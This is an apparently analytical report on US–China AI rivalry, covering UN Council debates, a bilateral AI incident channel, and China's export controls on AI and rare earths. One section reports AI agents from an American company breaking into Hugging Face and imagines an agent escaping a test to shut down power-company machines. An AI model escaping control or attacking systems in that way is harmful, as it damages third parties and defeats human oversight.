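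France also answered doubts about whether AI belongs in the Council by arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in cyber, biological and chemical matters, which are plainly matters of peace and security. The same reasoning could justify export controls, since a government that fears the spread of dangerous expertise may want to restrict the machines that supply it. The nuclear comparison doesn't settle the choice between export controls and agreed norms either, because states dealt with nuclear technology through both a nearly universal treaty and a supplier group that many countries resented.

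Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the AI companies were admitting "in stark terms" that governments could not rely on them to prevent a disaster. He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards. That will be difficult, because American officials do not want the G20 to create oversight bodies for AI. In the same week Britain announced a partnership with the United States on AI in defence, so it was pursuing common standards and a privileged relationship with the Americans at the same time.

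Liberia, an elected member of the Council, wanted the Council to act on AI before a disaster. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He warned against regulating AI too much as well as too little. His speech weakens Repkin's argument that the Council is the wrong place to address AI because it neglects the Global South. Although African states are under-represented on the Council, Liberia was asking it to do more.

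### A danger that controls do not address

No restriction on chip sales to China would have prevented the summer's attack on Hugging Face. The agents that broke in belonged to an American company with access to the best chips, and Hugging Face is American too. The attack did not fit the idea behind the chip controls, which is that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands.

Rivals therefore have a reason to cooperate on loss of control that they lacked in the arguments about missiles and surveillance. If a Chinese company made the same mistake, its agents could attack American computers without anyone in Beijing wanting it. The reverse is equally possible, so each government has an interest in the other's laboratories being careful. Bengio described the danger as one that no country can contain alone.

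But the same danger can also be an argument for restricting chips. Every additional developer with a large cluster adds another place where an experiment can go wrong. A country with a long lead could also slow down and test its models without fear of being overtaken, so on this view the controls give it time to work on safety. However, Trump and Kratsios were refusing to slow down, and a lead doesn't protect against loss of control if the leading country uses all of it to move faster.

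China's position has its own difficulty, because a developer cannot recall an openly published model if someone discovers a dangerous flaw. Fu wanted countries to share more AI technology and encouraged open-source development, which generally means publishing a model so that others can run and change it. Open publication has benefits, including more people looking for flaws, and Delangue recommended it as a way to spread control more widely. But a government that demands both open access to the most capable models and strict human control of them should explain how it would achieve both, and Fu apparently did not. The problem is much smaller for a hospital's model, so China's claim to peaceful uses is stronger for ordinary systems than for frontier ones.

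The shared danger changed what the two governments were willing to discuss, but Kratsios still offered American AI to allies and partners, and Fu still condemned exclusive circles.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before the summit, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. On 25 September the White House announced a looser "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

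The difference in wording may matter, because a notification mechanism suggests that a government must tell the other side when something happens, while a communication channel only gives it a way to do so. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had both. In 1963 they set up a hotline, which neither had to use, and in 1971 they signed an agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The arrangement described in published accounts of the Trump–Xi summit is more like the hotline. The accounts mention no duty to report, no definition of an incident and no deadline.

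The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes its subject as the risks and benefits of the technology.

Beijing did not comment at once. By the next day both governments had said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CBS News attributes that claim to the White House alone, and Chinese diplomats have continued to say "artificial intelligence" at the UN. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the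 idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

The reported results include no deal on AI chips. The two governments agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, but only for "non-sensitive goods", which hardly describes advanced chips. China also promised to buy American coal, and an American zoo was to receive two pandas. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was expected at the state dinner, so somebody may well have raised chips in private. Washington still tightened its controls eight weeks later.

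The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) mentions that the presidents planned to meet again in Shenzhen in November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any meeting of the dialogue or use of the channel.

### Whether a two-state channel is a third option

A channel between two governments avoids the main objections to both export controls and universal norms, because it denies nothing to anyone and does not need the consent of 193 states. It would not require Washington to accept global governance or Beijing to recognise the chip controls.

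It would be most useful for preventing a mistake about who is responsible for an attack. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and starts shutting down machines at a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would probably suspect the American government and might retaliate. A quick message identifying the agent and explaining how to stop it could prevent that, if Beijing believed it. Analysts told CBS News that the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, and that could include a dispute like this one.

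The channel does little for third countries. According to a headline in The News International, Australia learned of the intrusion into its health database only months afterwards, and it would not have learned sooner through a line between Washington and Beijing. No one would have had reason to use the line for the attack on Hugging Face either, since it involved two American companies. Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly that states should refuse to become "vassals" of either superpower, and proposed that independent countries pool their computing power to build an open model. A purely bilateral system would give them another reason to try, although they would probably need American chips.

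China's acceptance of the channel is also in tension with its statements that a few countries should not determine how the world governs AI. China can fairly reply that an incident channel sets no rules for anyone else. That would no longer be true if the dialogue began to produce testing standards or definitions of an incident, because other countries would then have to choose whether to adopt terms that two governments had set.

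This has worked reasonably well before. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states negotiated changes, and nearly every country eventually joined. Throughout that period, the United States and its allies also restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. A channel is therefore better seen as an addition to the other two policies than an alternative. It deals with accidents but does not settle who may have the technology or who writes the rules.

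### The Council returns to technology in November

On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Fu said that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or make conflicts worse. He urged states to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers, and inciting bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua. He again called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology.

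Ma Zhaoxu had used the same phrase about national security in the Council a year earlier, but Fu had a stronger example to support it. The new American rule on data centres abroad had taken effect five days before, and it affected companies in countries that had no dispute with Washington. Fu did not mention the rule in the reported parts of his speech, but he added that no state should use a technological advantage to violate another's sovereignty or interfere in its internal affairs. That could describe a licence requirement that applies to a data centre in Malaysia, though it could equally describe spying or a cyberattack.

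Russia's demand for consensus, meanwhile, depends heavily on the forum. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on 25 November, says that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft leaves out military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, complained that Western states had tried to stop it, and said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations.

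The Assembly had adopted its three earlier resolutions on governing AI and building AI capacity without a vote. Two months before the committee voted, Repkin had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus to take account of every member state's interests. Russia went ahead despite 57 objections, with a majority of the yes and no votes on its side.

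## China's own export controls on AI technology and rare earths

On 21 October 2026 China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Five days earlier, it had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It was already restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and in 2025 it had announced licence requirements for some magnets made in other countries.

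### Two laws and two kinds of list

The commerce ministry, often called MOFCOM, controls exports under two bodies of law that had different purposes at first.

The older law is the Foreign Trade Law, under which the ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. CISTEC's *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025), a note by a Japanese centre for trade security, traces the catalogue to China's entry into the WTO in 2001, when free trade became the general rule and the catalogue listed the exceptions. It originally covered ordinary technologies with no link to security, and the ministry added more sensitive ones in 2020. Exporters of technologies outside the catalogue only have to register the contract, as the ministry explained in July 2025.

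The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers arms, nuclear items, dual-use goods and anything else that affects China's "national security and interests". Officials can interpret "interests" broadly. The law also allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm it. A year after the law took effect, Chinese diplomats took the complaint about such abuse to the UN General Assembly.

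Since December 2024, regulations under this law have allowed the ministry to control some goods made abroad. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* concludes that two American rules inspired them: the foreign direct product rule and the "de minimis" rule, which covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. But the Chinese regulations only say that the ministry "may" require a licence, so they had no effect on foreign factories until the ministry chose to use them.

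### Recommendation algorithms in 2020

China first controlled exports of AI technology during the dispute over TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020 President Trump moved to ban the app in the United States unless ByteDance sold its American business. Three weeks after his first order, China's commerce ministry revised its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports for the first time in twelve years. Clifford Chance's *The legal landscape for artificial intelligence in Mainland China* quotes one of the new entries as "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". That describes the software that picks videos for TikTok's users, so ByteDance needed a Chinese licence to sell it along with the app.

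It is hard to find a military reason for China's decision to put recommendation algorithms on its export control list, and the American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres exempts similar software. The listing did give Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

China therefore controlled exports of an AI technology two years before the American chip rule and a year before its own first resolution on peaceful uses. But the United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and in May 2020 it extended those restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

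### Rare earths in 2025

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most countries, it began requiring licences to export seven of them to any country. It issued the licences slowly, and within two months a shortage of parts had stopped work at a Ford plant in Chicago and on a Suzuki car line in Japan.

On 9 October the ministry went much further. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* lists five more elements that the ministry put under control, and describes Notice No. 61, which used the power over foreign-made goods for the first time. Under the notice, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to sell certain magnets and other materials to a third country if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology.

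A Japanese factory selling a $50 magnet to a German company would need Beijing's permission if the magnet contained five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold is 25%, although Washington applies no minimum to some advanced chipmaking machines.

The rules also affected AI chips, because the machines that make them contain rare-earth magnets. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the ministry would look more closely at sales connected with advanced chips and with AI that might have military uses. The firm also criticised the rules for covering a wide range of commercial goods "without reference to their national security applications". That criticism is fair, but the American controls also cover chips for civilian uses, such as those in a hospital.

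Another notice issued the same day, No. 62, restricted know-how for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and for making magnets from them. It also required Chinese citizens and companies to get a licence before supplying even uncontrolled goods or services that they knew would help such work abroad. The United States had imposed a similar requirement in 2022 on Americans supporting advanced chip production in China. Both governments were using export controls to stop other countries from building these industries.

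### The suspension and what remains in force

Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, points to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's decision ten days earlier, on 29 September, to restrict any firm in which blacklisted companies held at least half the shares. This extended the restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries, many of them Chinese.

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. The requirements for foreign-made magnets were due to start on 1 December 2025, so they never took effect.

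The suspension did not cover the licences introduced in April 2025. In June 2026 MOFCOM (2026) published new procedures for reporting violations of the controls on strategic minerals, so it was evidently still enforcing them. Neither government appears to have announced the return of the October measures since 10 November. But China suspended its measures rather than repealing them, and the ministry could revive them at short notice, so a magnet maker in Japan or Germany has to plan for that possibility.

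### The draft of 16 October 2026

The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed its AI controls under the older of the two laws. Its Announcement No. 48, issued with the science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

Companies would be barred from exporting the most sensitive AI technologies. Between them, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) list in this prohibited group the core technology of models trained on China's most sensitive data, and agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure. The ministry also lists software that writes and alters malicious code by itself. Companies would need a licence to export technologies in the restricted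 group, which includes AI-assisted searches for security flaws, some chip designs and the core technology of large models.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Guangzhou magazine, sets out the tests for large models. Any one of these is enough to put a model in the restricted group:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
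- it is among the ten most capable in the world.

Separate tests apply to agents. One covers planning software that can break a task into at least 20 steps and meets set levels of accuracy. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together at once.

The Biden administration's tier rule also used the figure of 10²⁶ operations, controlling closed models above that level. A Chinese state research institute translated the American rule that May, saying it hoped to help government departments. The ministry may have taken the number from there, though other governments have used it too.

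If an American company releases a better model, it can push a Chinese model out of the top ten. The ranking test would then no longer cover the Chinese model, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

### What companies could still export

The draft does not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers. 荣 applies this exemption to particular models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, but the controls would not affect the open version the company has published. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the size limit, and ranks in the top ten, but it is also open. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit and closed, so it would need a licence.

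A company that wants to publish a new model above the limits is in a slightly different position, because its technology is not yet public. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, which it says would normally allow export as soon as the company files. It also promises them for several other activities, including joint research abroad and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas.

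Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. For example, a hospital in Jakarta could send questions to ERNIE 5.0 without a Chinese licence. Installing the model on the hospital's machines would be an export, so Baidu would need a licence. If Baidu ran the model on its own cloud servers in Singapore, it could expect to get the licence automatically.

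The ministry had considered a stricter measure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Chinese models have won foreign customers with low prices, and the companies would have lost business if the ministry had closed off access.

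### Registration now and licences later

The public could comment until 15 November. No final list appears to have followed by early December, so interim rules still apply. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a ministry website before exporting any of the 40 technologies. They must also register exports that were already under way on that date. Each registration includes the buyer, destination, intended use and expected price.

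The duty to register applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. Registration lets officials see what is leaving the country, but it is not a licence, and the announcement sets no criteria for refusal.

The point about foreign control applies to Manus, a Chinese company whose AI agent became famous in 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. According to 荣, the case played an important part in shaping the new controls.

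According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, an exporter of a technology on the restricted list needs a letter of intent from the ministry before it can negotiate in substance or sign a contract. It must then apply for the licence itself within three years of the letter.

The list may change before it is final. The ministry took a year to finalize the draft it published in December 2022, and Hogan Lovells notes that it dropped some overly broad restrictions during that time. The revision cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

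### How the Chinese and American controls compare

| | US chip rules | Chinese rare-earth rules of 2025 | Chinese AI draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object controlled | AI chips above set performance levels; chipmaking machines | Rare earths, some magnets, and know-how for making them | Large models, agents, computing clusters, chip design and other AI technology |
| Targets | Mainly China; also countries from which chips may reach it | All countries | All countries, with easier terms for members of China's AI organisation |
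| Reach abroad | Chips made abroad with US technology; foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Magnets made abroad with Chinese material or technology (suspended before it took effect) | Chinese technology installed or owned abroad, but not products made with it |
| Exemptions | Chips below the limits; data centres for commercial recommender systems | Humanitarian uses, such as medical emergencies | Public technology; use through websites, apps and programming interfaces |
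| Stated reason | Military use, surveillance and keeping a lead | "National security and interests" | Preventing misuse and loss of control |

The American controls withhold the hardware that a country needs to build its own AI, while China would mostly let foreigners use its AI but restrict their ability to own or copy the underlying technology. The Chinese draft is much milder for the hospital in Jakarta, but the difference would be smaller for a foreign company that wants to compete with Baidu.

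### Whether the replies answer the charge of inconsistency

When the Biden administration issued its tier rule in January 2025, the Chinese ministry called it an "abuse of export controls", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*. Chinese media have continued to contrast the two countries' approaches. Less than four weeks after the ministry published its own draft, 环球时报's commentary *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (12 November 2026) claimed that China had not answered the American blockade by building another wall.

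China's export controls don't in themselves contradict what it has argued at the UN. In its 2024 working paper on peaceful uses, China accepted necessary controls and asked governments to explain any tightening. The ministry explained the October draft and invited comments. The standard of necessity that China applies to other countries' controls is a harder test for its own.

Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told the Global Times that the catalogue rests firmly on domestic law and conforms to international rules. It does rest on domestic law, but so do the American controls. The AI draft is fairly safe under international rules because the WTO's ban on export restrictions applies to goods, and the draft mainly covers know-how. Rare earths are goods, and in 2014 China lost a WTO case over earlier limits on exporting them. China would probably have to defend its present licences by invoking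 the security exception, as the United States has done in response to China's own complaint about chips.

The ministry's spokesperson also said that the October revision was routine and not aimed at any country. The draft names no country, so this claim is easier to support than a similar claim about the American rules would be. But the ministry promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July. China complains about exclusive clubs but is offering better terms to members of its own, although any country can presumably join.

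Other Chinese controls are openly discriminatory. In January 2026, during a quarrel over Taiwan, the ministry banned exports of dual-use items to Japan's military or to anyone who might strengthen it. The Chinese law firm Han Kun described the ban as clearly directed at one country, like an earlier measure against the United States. In June MOFCOM (2026) put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list, including a defence research institute. China may have good reasons to deny goods to a foreign military, but the United States gives the same kind of reason for its chip controls.

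The ministry defends the AI controls mainly by citing the risk of misuse. Its spokesperson warned that non-state groups or other malicious actors could use self-altering malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. This is a convincing reason for the entries on malicious code and security flaws. The risk of misuse may also explain the ban on exporting models trained on China's most sensitive data, since such models might leak some of that data.

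It explains the controls on large models less well. A criminal could misuse a powerful model through a programming interface, which the draft does not restrict. The ministry could answer that the developer can monitor its servers and cut off a dangerous user. That answer would not apply to openly published models, which the ministry wants to make easy to release.

The ministry has also given reasons that have little to do with danger. When it added battery technology to the catalogue in July 2025, it said the aim was to protect China's "economic security and development interests". In October 2026 it promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, and Cui said the catalogue would keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" the best. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists protecting core technologies among the aims. China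 is trying to keep its lead in the technologies where it has one. The treaties that its diplomats cite give no more support for refusing exports on that ground than for the American wish for a lead in chips.

Another argument is that China is only responding to the United States, and the dates often fit. The ministry listed recommendation algorithms three weeks after Trump's order on TikTok, and it issued the October 2025 rules ten days after the American ownership rule. But the April 2025 licences were a response to tariffs, not export controls. The AI draft had been in preparation since at least July 2026. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), thought it could be seen as a response to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies.

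The official texts do not support the reply that China's controls are a response to American ones. China's law allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls, and the ministry could have openly used that power against the United States. Instead, it required licences for exports to every country and described the revision of its AI controls as routine. The requirement also covers, for example, Kenyan and Brazilian companies that have done nothing to provoke a response.

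The ministry also said that all major economies control exports of such technologies to some degree, and that China had followed common international practice. This is the easiest of its replies to verify. It is also close to the sovereignty argument that Britain made against China's 2021 resolution on peaceful uses.

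## Whether appeals to consensus are a response to technology controls

China restricts exports while its diplomats condemn the abuse of export controls. This has added to a common suspicion that China praises consensus mainly because American controls hurt it. Analysts have offered at least three other explanations: China is continuing an older claim by developing countries, it wants their support, and it is worried about AI.

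### The explanations and their advocates

Many analysts think China appeals to consensus in order to weaken technology controls. The Diplomat (2023) found an "implicit critique of U.S. export controls" in Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and The Wire China (2023) called it a "not-too-veiled shot". Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, stress fear more than ambition, arguing that China became more active at the UN because chip controls, limits on investment and American-led groups of democracies threatened to isolate it.

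A Chinese official has come close to confirming this. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* reports that an official of China's internet regulator condemned the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and called "common development" a prerequisite for "common governance". That sounds as if China will discuss shared rules on the condition that others share the technology.

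Others emphasise the history of the complaint. In a paper for SIPRI (2024), Brockmann, Bromley and Maletta accept that many states see China's resolutions on peaceful uses as an attack on the American controls. But they think the resolutions won support by drawing on a "wider set of grievances". Members of the Non-Aligned Movement had complained for years that trade restrictions denied them technology promised in the weapons treaties. Developing countries' grievances are perhaps more about national export controls and Western sanctions than about the supplier groups.

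According to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that a few rich economies and their technology companies take data from developing countries and keep the profits. He is applying an old complaint to AI, and he combines it with opposition to technology controls, which he criticizes as "small yards and high fences".

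Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China wants developing countries to accept its state-centred way of governing technology. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, add a commercial motive, since setting standards makes it easier for a country's companies to sell abroad. They acknowledge that China's engagement may be "more performative than substantive", but think it would improve China's reputation anyway. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that many Chinese scholars consider the West an unwilling partner and advise China to turn to the Global South and study what those countries need.

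The remaining explanation is that Chinese leaders are worried about AI. Sihao Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, thinks the 2023 initiative was meant to win over developing countries and resist the chip controls. But he also finds serious proposals in it, such as testing AI systems according to their risk and cooperating against misuse by terrorists. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which compares statements from the two countries, also found Chinese interest in managing risks jointly, as well as strong concern about equal access.

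These motives can coexist, and different parts of the government may have different ones. The internet regulator and the science ministry drafted the 2023 initiative, The Wire China reports, while the commerce ministry answers American export rules. Still, the explanations lead to different expectations:

| China's main motive | Timing of its appeals | If the US sells more chips | What China would accept |
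|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening the controls | More frequent or sharper after US rules | Milder criticism, and a welcome for the chips | Limits on everyone's export controls, if it gained more than it lost |
| An older claim to technology | Similar language before the chip rules | No change | The same standard for its own exports |
| Support and standing | Tied to summits and votes | No change | Spending on aid and training |
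| Concern about AI risk | Tied to advances and accidents in AI | No change | Limits on its own developers |

### What China said before October 2022

China made much the same argument before the first American rule on AI chips. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021) called for AI norms "based on broad consensus". It also opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and claimed a right for all countries to "technological progress and peaceful uses". Ma Zhaoxu repeated the first two points almost word for word in the Security Council nearly four years later.

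China took its resolution on peaceful uses to the General Assembly in autumn 2021. *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses*, issued by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in April 2022, described the peaceful use of science and technology as an inalienable right. Both came before the chip rule of October 2022, so the rule cannot have created the argument.

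However, China may have been responding to earlier American controls. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that in 2015 the United States stopped Intel and other companies from supplying advanced chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. It later restricted sales to Huawei and blacklisted several Chinese AI companies. Qiao-Franco and van Beek connect that blacklisting to Chinese complaints about "ideological lines", which also appear in the 2021 paper. They date China's campaign for an equal share in AI's benefits to about 2019, when several of these restrictions were in place. October 2022 is therefore a poor dividing line between statements made before and after American controls. A cleaner comparison would need Chinese statements from before 2015, but governments at the UN hardly discussed AI then.

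China's wording became sharper after the chip rule. In its 2021 paper, China did not mention exclusive groups or accuse anyone of obstructing other countries. In November 2022, about six weeks after the rule, it denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development in a paper on AI ethics, as Sihao Huang notes. Zhang Jun made the same accusation in the Security Council in July 2023.

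The chip controls probably intensified a complaint that China already had. This fits a 2026 SIPRI paper in which Maletta and Su write that one can "partly" see China's criticism at the UN as a response to American controls. Diplomatic criticism was also one of the few responses China had ready. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* describes China's reaction in the first months as relatively muted, though China criticised the controls in several diplomatic forums.

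### The initiative that came a day after a chip rule

The United States tightened its export controls on chips on 17 October 2023, and Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative the next day. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, immediately linked the two, writing that the initiative came as the United States intensified its "arbitrary restrictions".

The schedule of international meetings explains the date of Xi's announcement at least as well as the American rule does. Xi was speaking at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's infrastructure programme, held on 17 and 18 October according to the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, 2023). Britain was to hold its AI Safety Summit two weeks later, and the G7 was also working on AI, so China had good reason to publish its own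 principles first. Two agencies are also unlikely to have drafted those principles overnight in response to the rule. China's commerce ministry did respond directly to the rule on 18 October, but in a separate statement.

Such coincidences are also less remarkable than they look. Suppose that over four years the United States tightened its controls 12 times and China made 30 prominent statements on AI governance, with no connection between the dates. The chance that a particular statement fell on the day after an American rule would be 12 in 1,461, or about 0.8%. But the chance that at least one of the 30 did so would be:

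1 − (1 − 12/1,461)³⁰ ≈ 22%

The numbers are invented, but they show that anyone who searches a long record for a striking pair of dates has a fair chance of finding one.

The initiative may still have been a response to the 2022 rule, which its drafters had had a year to consider. Its criticism of technological monopolies and coercive measures is better evidence of this than its date. The date is consistent with a response, but the initiative could have followed the rule for unrelated reasons.

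### What happened when chip sales resumed

China kept criticizing technology controls after the United States began to loosen them, which suggests that it did not mainly want American chips. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, and in September Ma attacked "high fences" in the Security Council. Washington opened the way to sales of the stronger H200 that winter, but Fu Cong was still condemning the abuse of export controls in March 2026. In July China submitted a position paper to a UN body on information security, which *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presented as a call for equality in AI.

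This is strong evidence against the simplest suspicion, that China talks about consensus to get chips, but weaker evidence against the idea that it wants to discredit the controls in general. The United States was still withholding its best chips and the machines to make them, and it had shown with the H20 that it could stop sales by letter. So China could reasonably keep attacking the controls while pushing its companies to buy Chinese chips.

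China also kept courting developing countries through efforts that did not depend on how many chips Nvidia could sell in China. Semafor reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials and executives promoted open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries on the sidelines of a UN conference. CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that two months later Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies.

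China's resolution on peaceful uses gives a better idea of how these motives combine. In the 2024 version, China complained more sharply about restrictions but demanded less from the supplier groups. The sharper complaint fits with China resisting the growing American controls, while the milder demand could be explained by a wish to win votes. SIPRI's figures suggest that China did win them. In the General Assembly, 78 states voted for the resolution in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024. Fifteen states, including Brazil, Colombia and Zambia, newly supported it in 2024, while only four earlier supporters abstained or did not vote.

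### What China has been willing to pay for

A government's spending and the limits it accepts are better evidence of what it wants than its speeches. China has spent money on its standing at the UN. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that it replaced the United States as the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget and pays about $6.6 million a year to the International Telecommunication Union. At the General Assembly in September 2025, it promised $10 million for a development facility run with the UN, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025). These sums are small for China, but they help the organisations it wants to influence.

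China has been much less willing to limit itself. In 2021 it joined other UNESCO members in adopting non-binding guidelines on AI ethics that reject mass surveillance, but CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) did not expect China to end its own surveillance programme. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) made a similar objection to China's 2021 paper on military AI, and China has not answered that objection in its later offers in Geneva.

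China's own export controls are the hardest evidence to reconcile with a sincere belief that every country has a right to technology. Maletta and Su describe them as "retaliatory and coercive". Companies and other organisations on China's Unreliable Entity List can be barred from trade with China. China added more than 50 in 2025, compared with four in 2024. Maletta and Su add that officials in Beijing see no contradiction, because they present the controls as protecting China's security. American officials also justify their controls on security grounds.

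China's domestic rules are better evidence of concern about risk. Companies must label deepfakes, for example, and the authorities can fine those that don't. These rules burden Chinese companies, so the government did not adopt them only to impress foreign diplomats. Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that regulators had put the harms of AI high on their agenda by 2017, which was long before the chip controls.

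Beijing does not always worry about the same AI risks as Yoshua Bengio. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an appeal for AI *anquan* can cover a model that escapes human control as well as one that criticises the Communist Party. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China has so far treated AI safety mainly as protection of the regime. They cite a government think tank's test of how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial disputes.

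Concern about risk has not yet led China to accept an international limit on its AI developers. The United States has not offered to accept one either, so this may be weaker evidence about China than it seems. A mutual limit with credible checks would test China's intentions much better than another speech about human control.

### What counts of UN speeches can show

Researchers have tried to measure what governments say about AI at the UN, mostly by studying the General Debate, in which national leaders address the General Assembly each year. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a database of these speeches, argues that they reveal national priorities better than the limited number of votes, because speakers are freer to choose their subjects. It also warns that governments use the speeches strategically.

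The Digital Watch Observatory (2023) counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI in that year's debate. Digital subjects made up 2.51% of the text. Speakers raised digital development in 44 speeches, cybersecurity in 23 and human rights in relation to technology in six. These figures fit the view that many governments see new technology largely as a development issue and would have reason to listen to China when it talks about access.

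For the 2025 debate, the observatory used human analysts and AI to identify 1,281 separate arguments and classed 297 of them, about 23%, as concerning AI or digital issues. The 2023 figure is a share of words, while the 2025 figure is a share of arguments, and a single sentence can contain an argument. The difference between the figures therefore does not mean that attention rose ninefold in two years.

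The automated counts also need checking. The 2025 list attributes the same paragraph about AI and development to both Costa Rica and Latvia. Digital Watch Observatory's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* counts 377 mentions of AI by 19 speakers at the Security Council meeting of December 2024, but gives the total speaking time as 7,913.9 minutes, or five and a half days, when the unit should be seconds.

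*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) covers 35 speeches and other public statements made by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. It sorts them into three groups, using categories drawn from the texts instead of automated topic modelling. According to the paper, the sample is not fully representative, and the way a government presents AI may differ from what it does.

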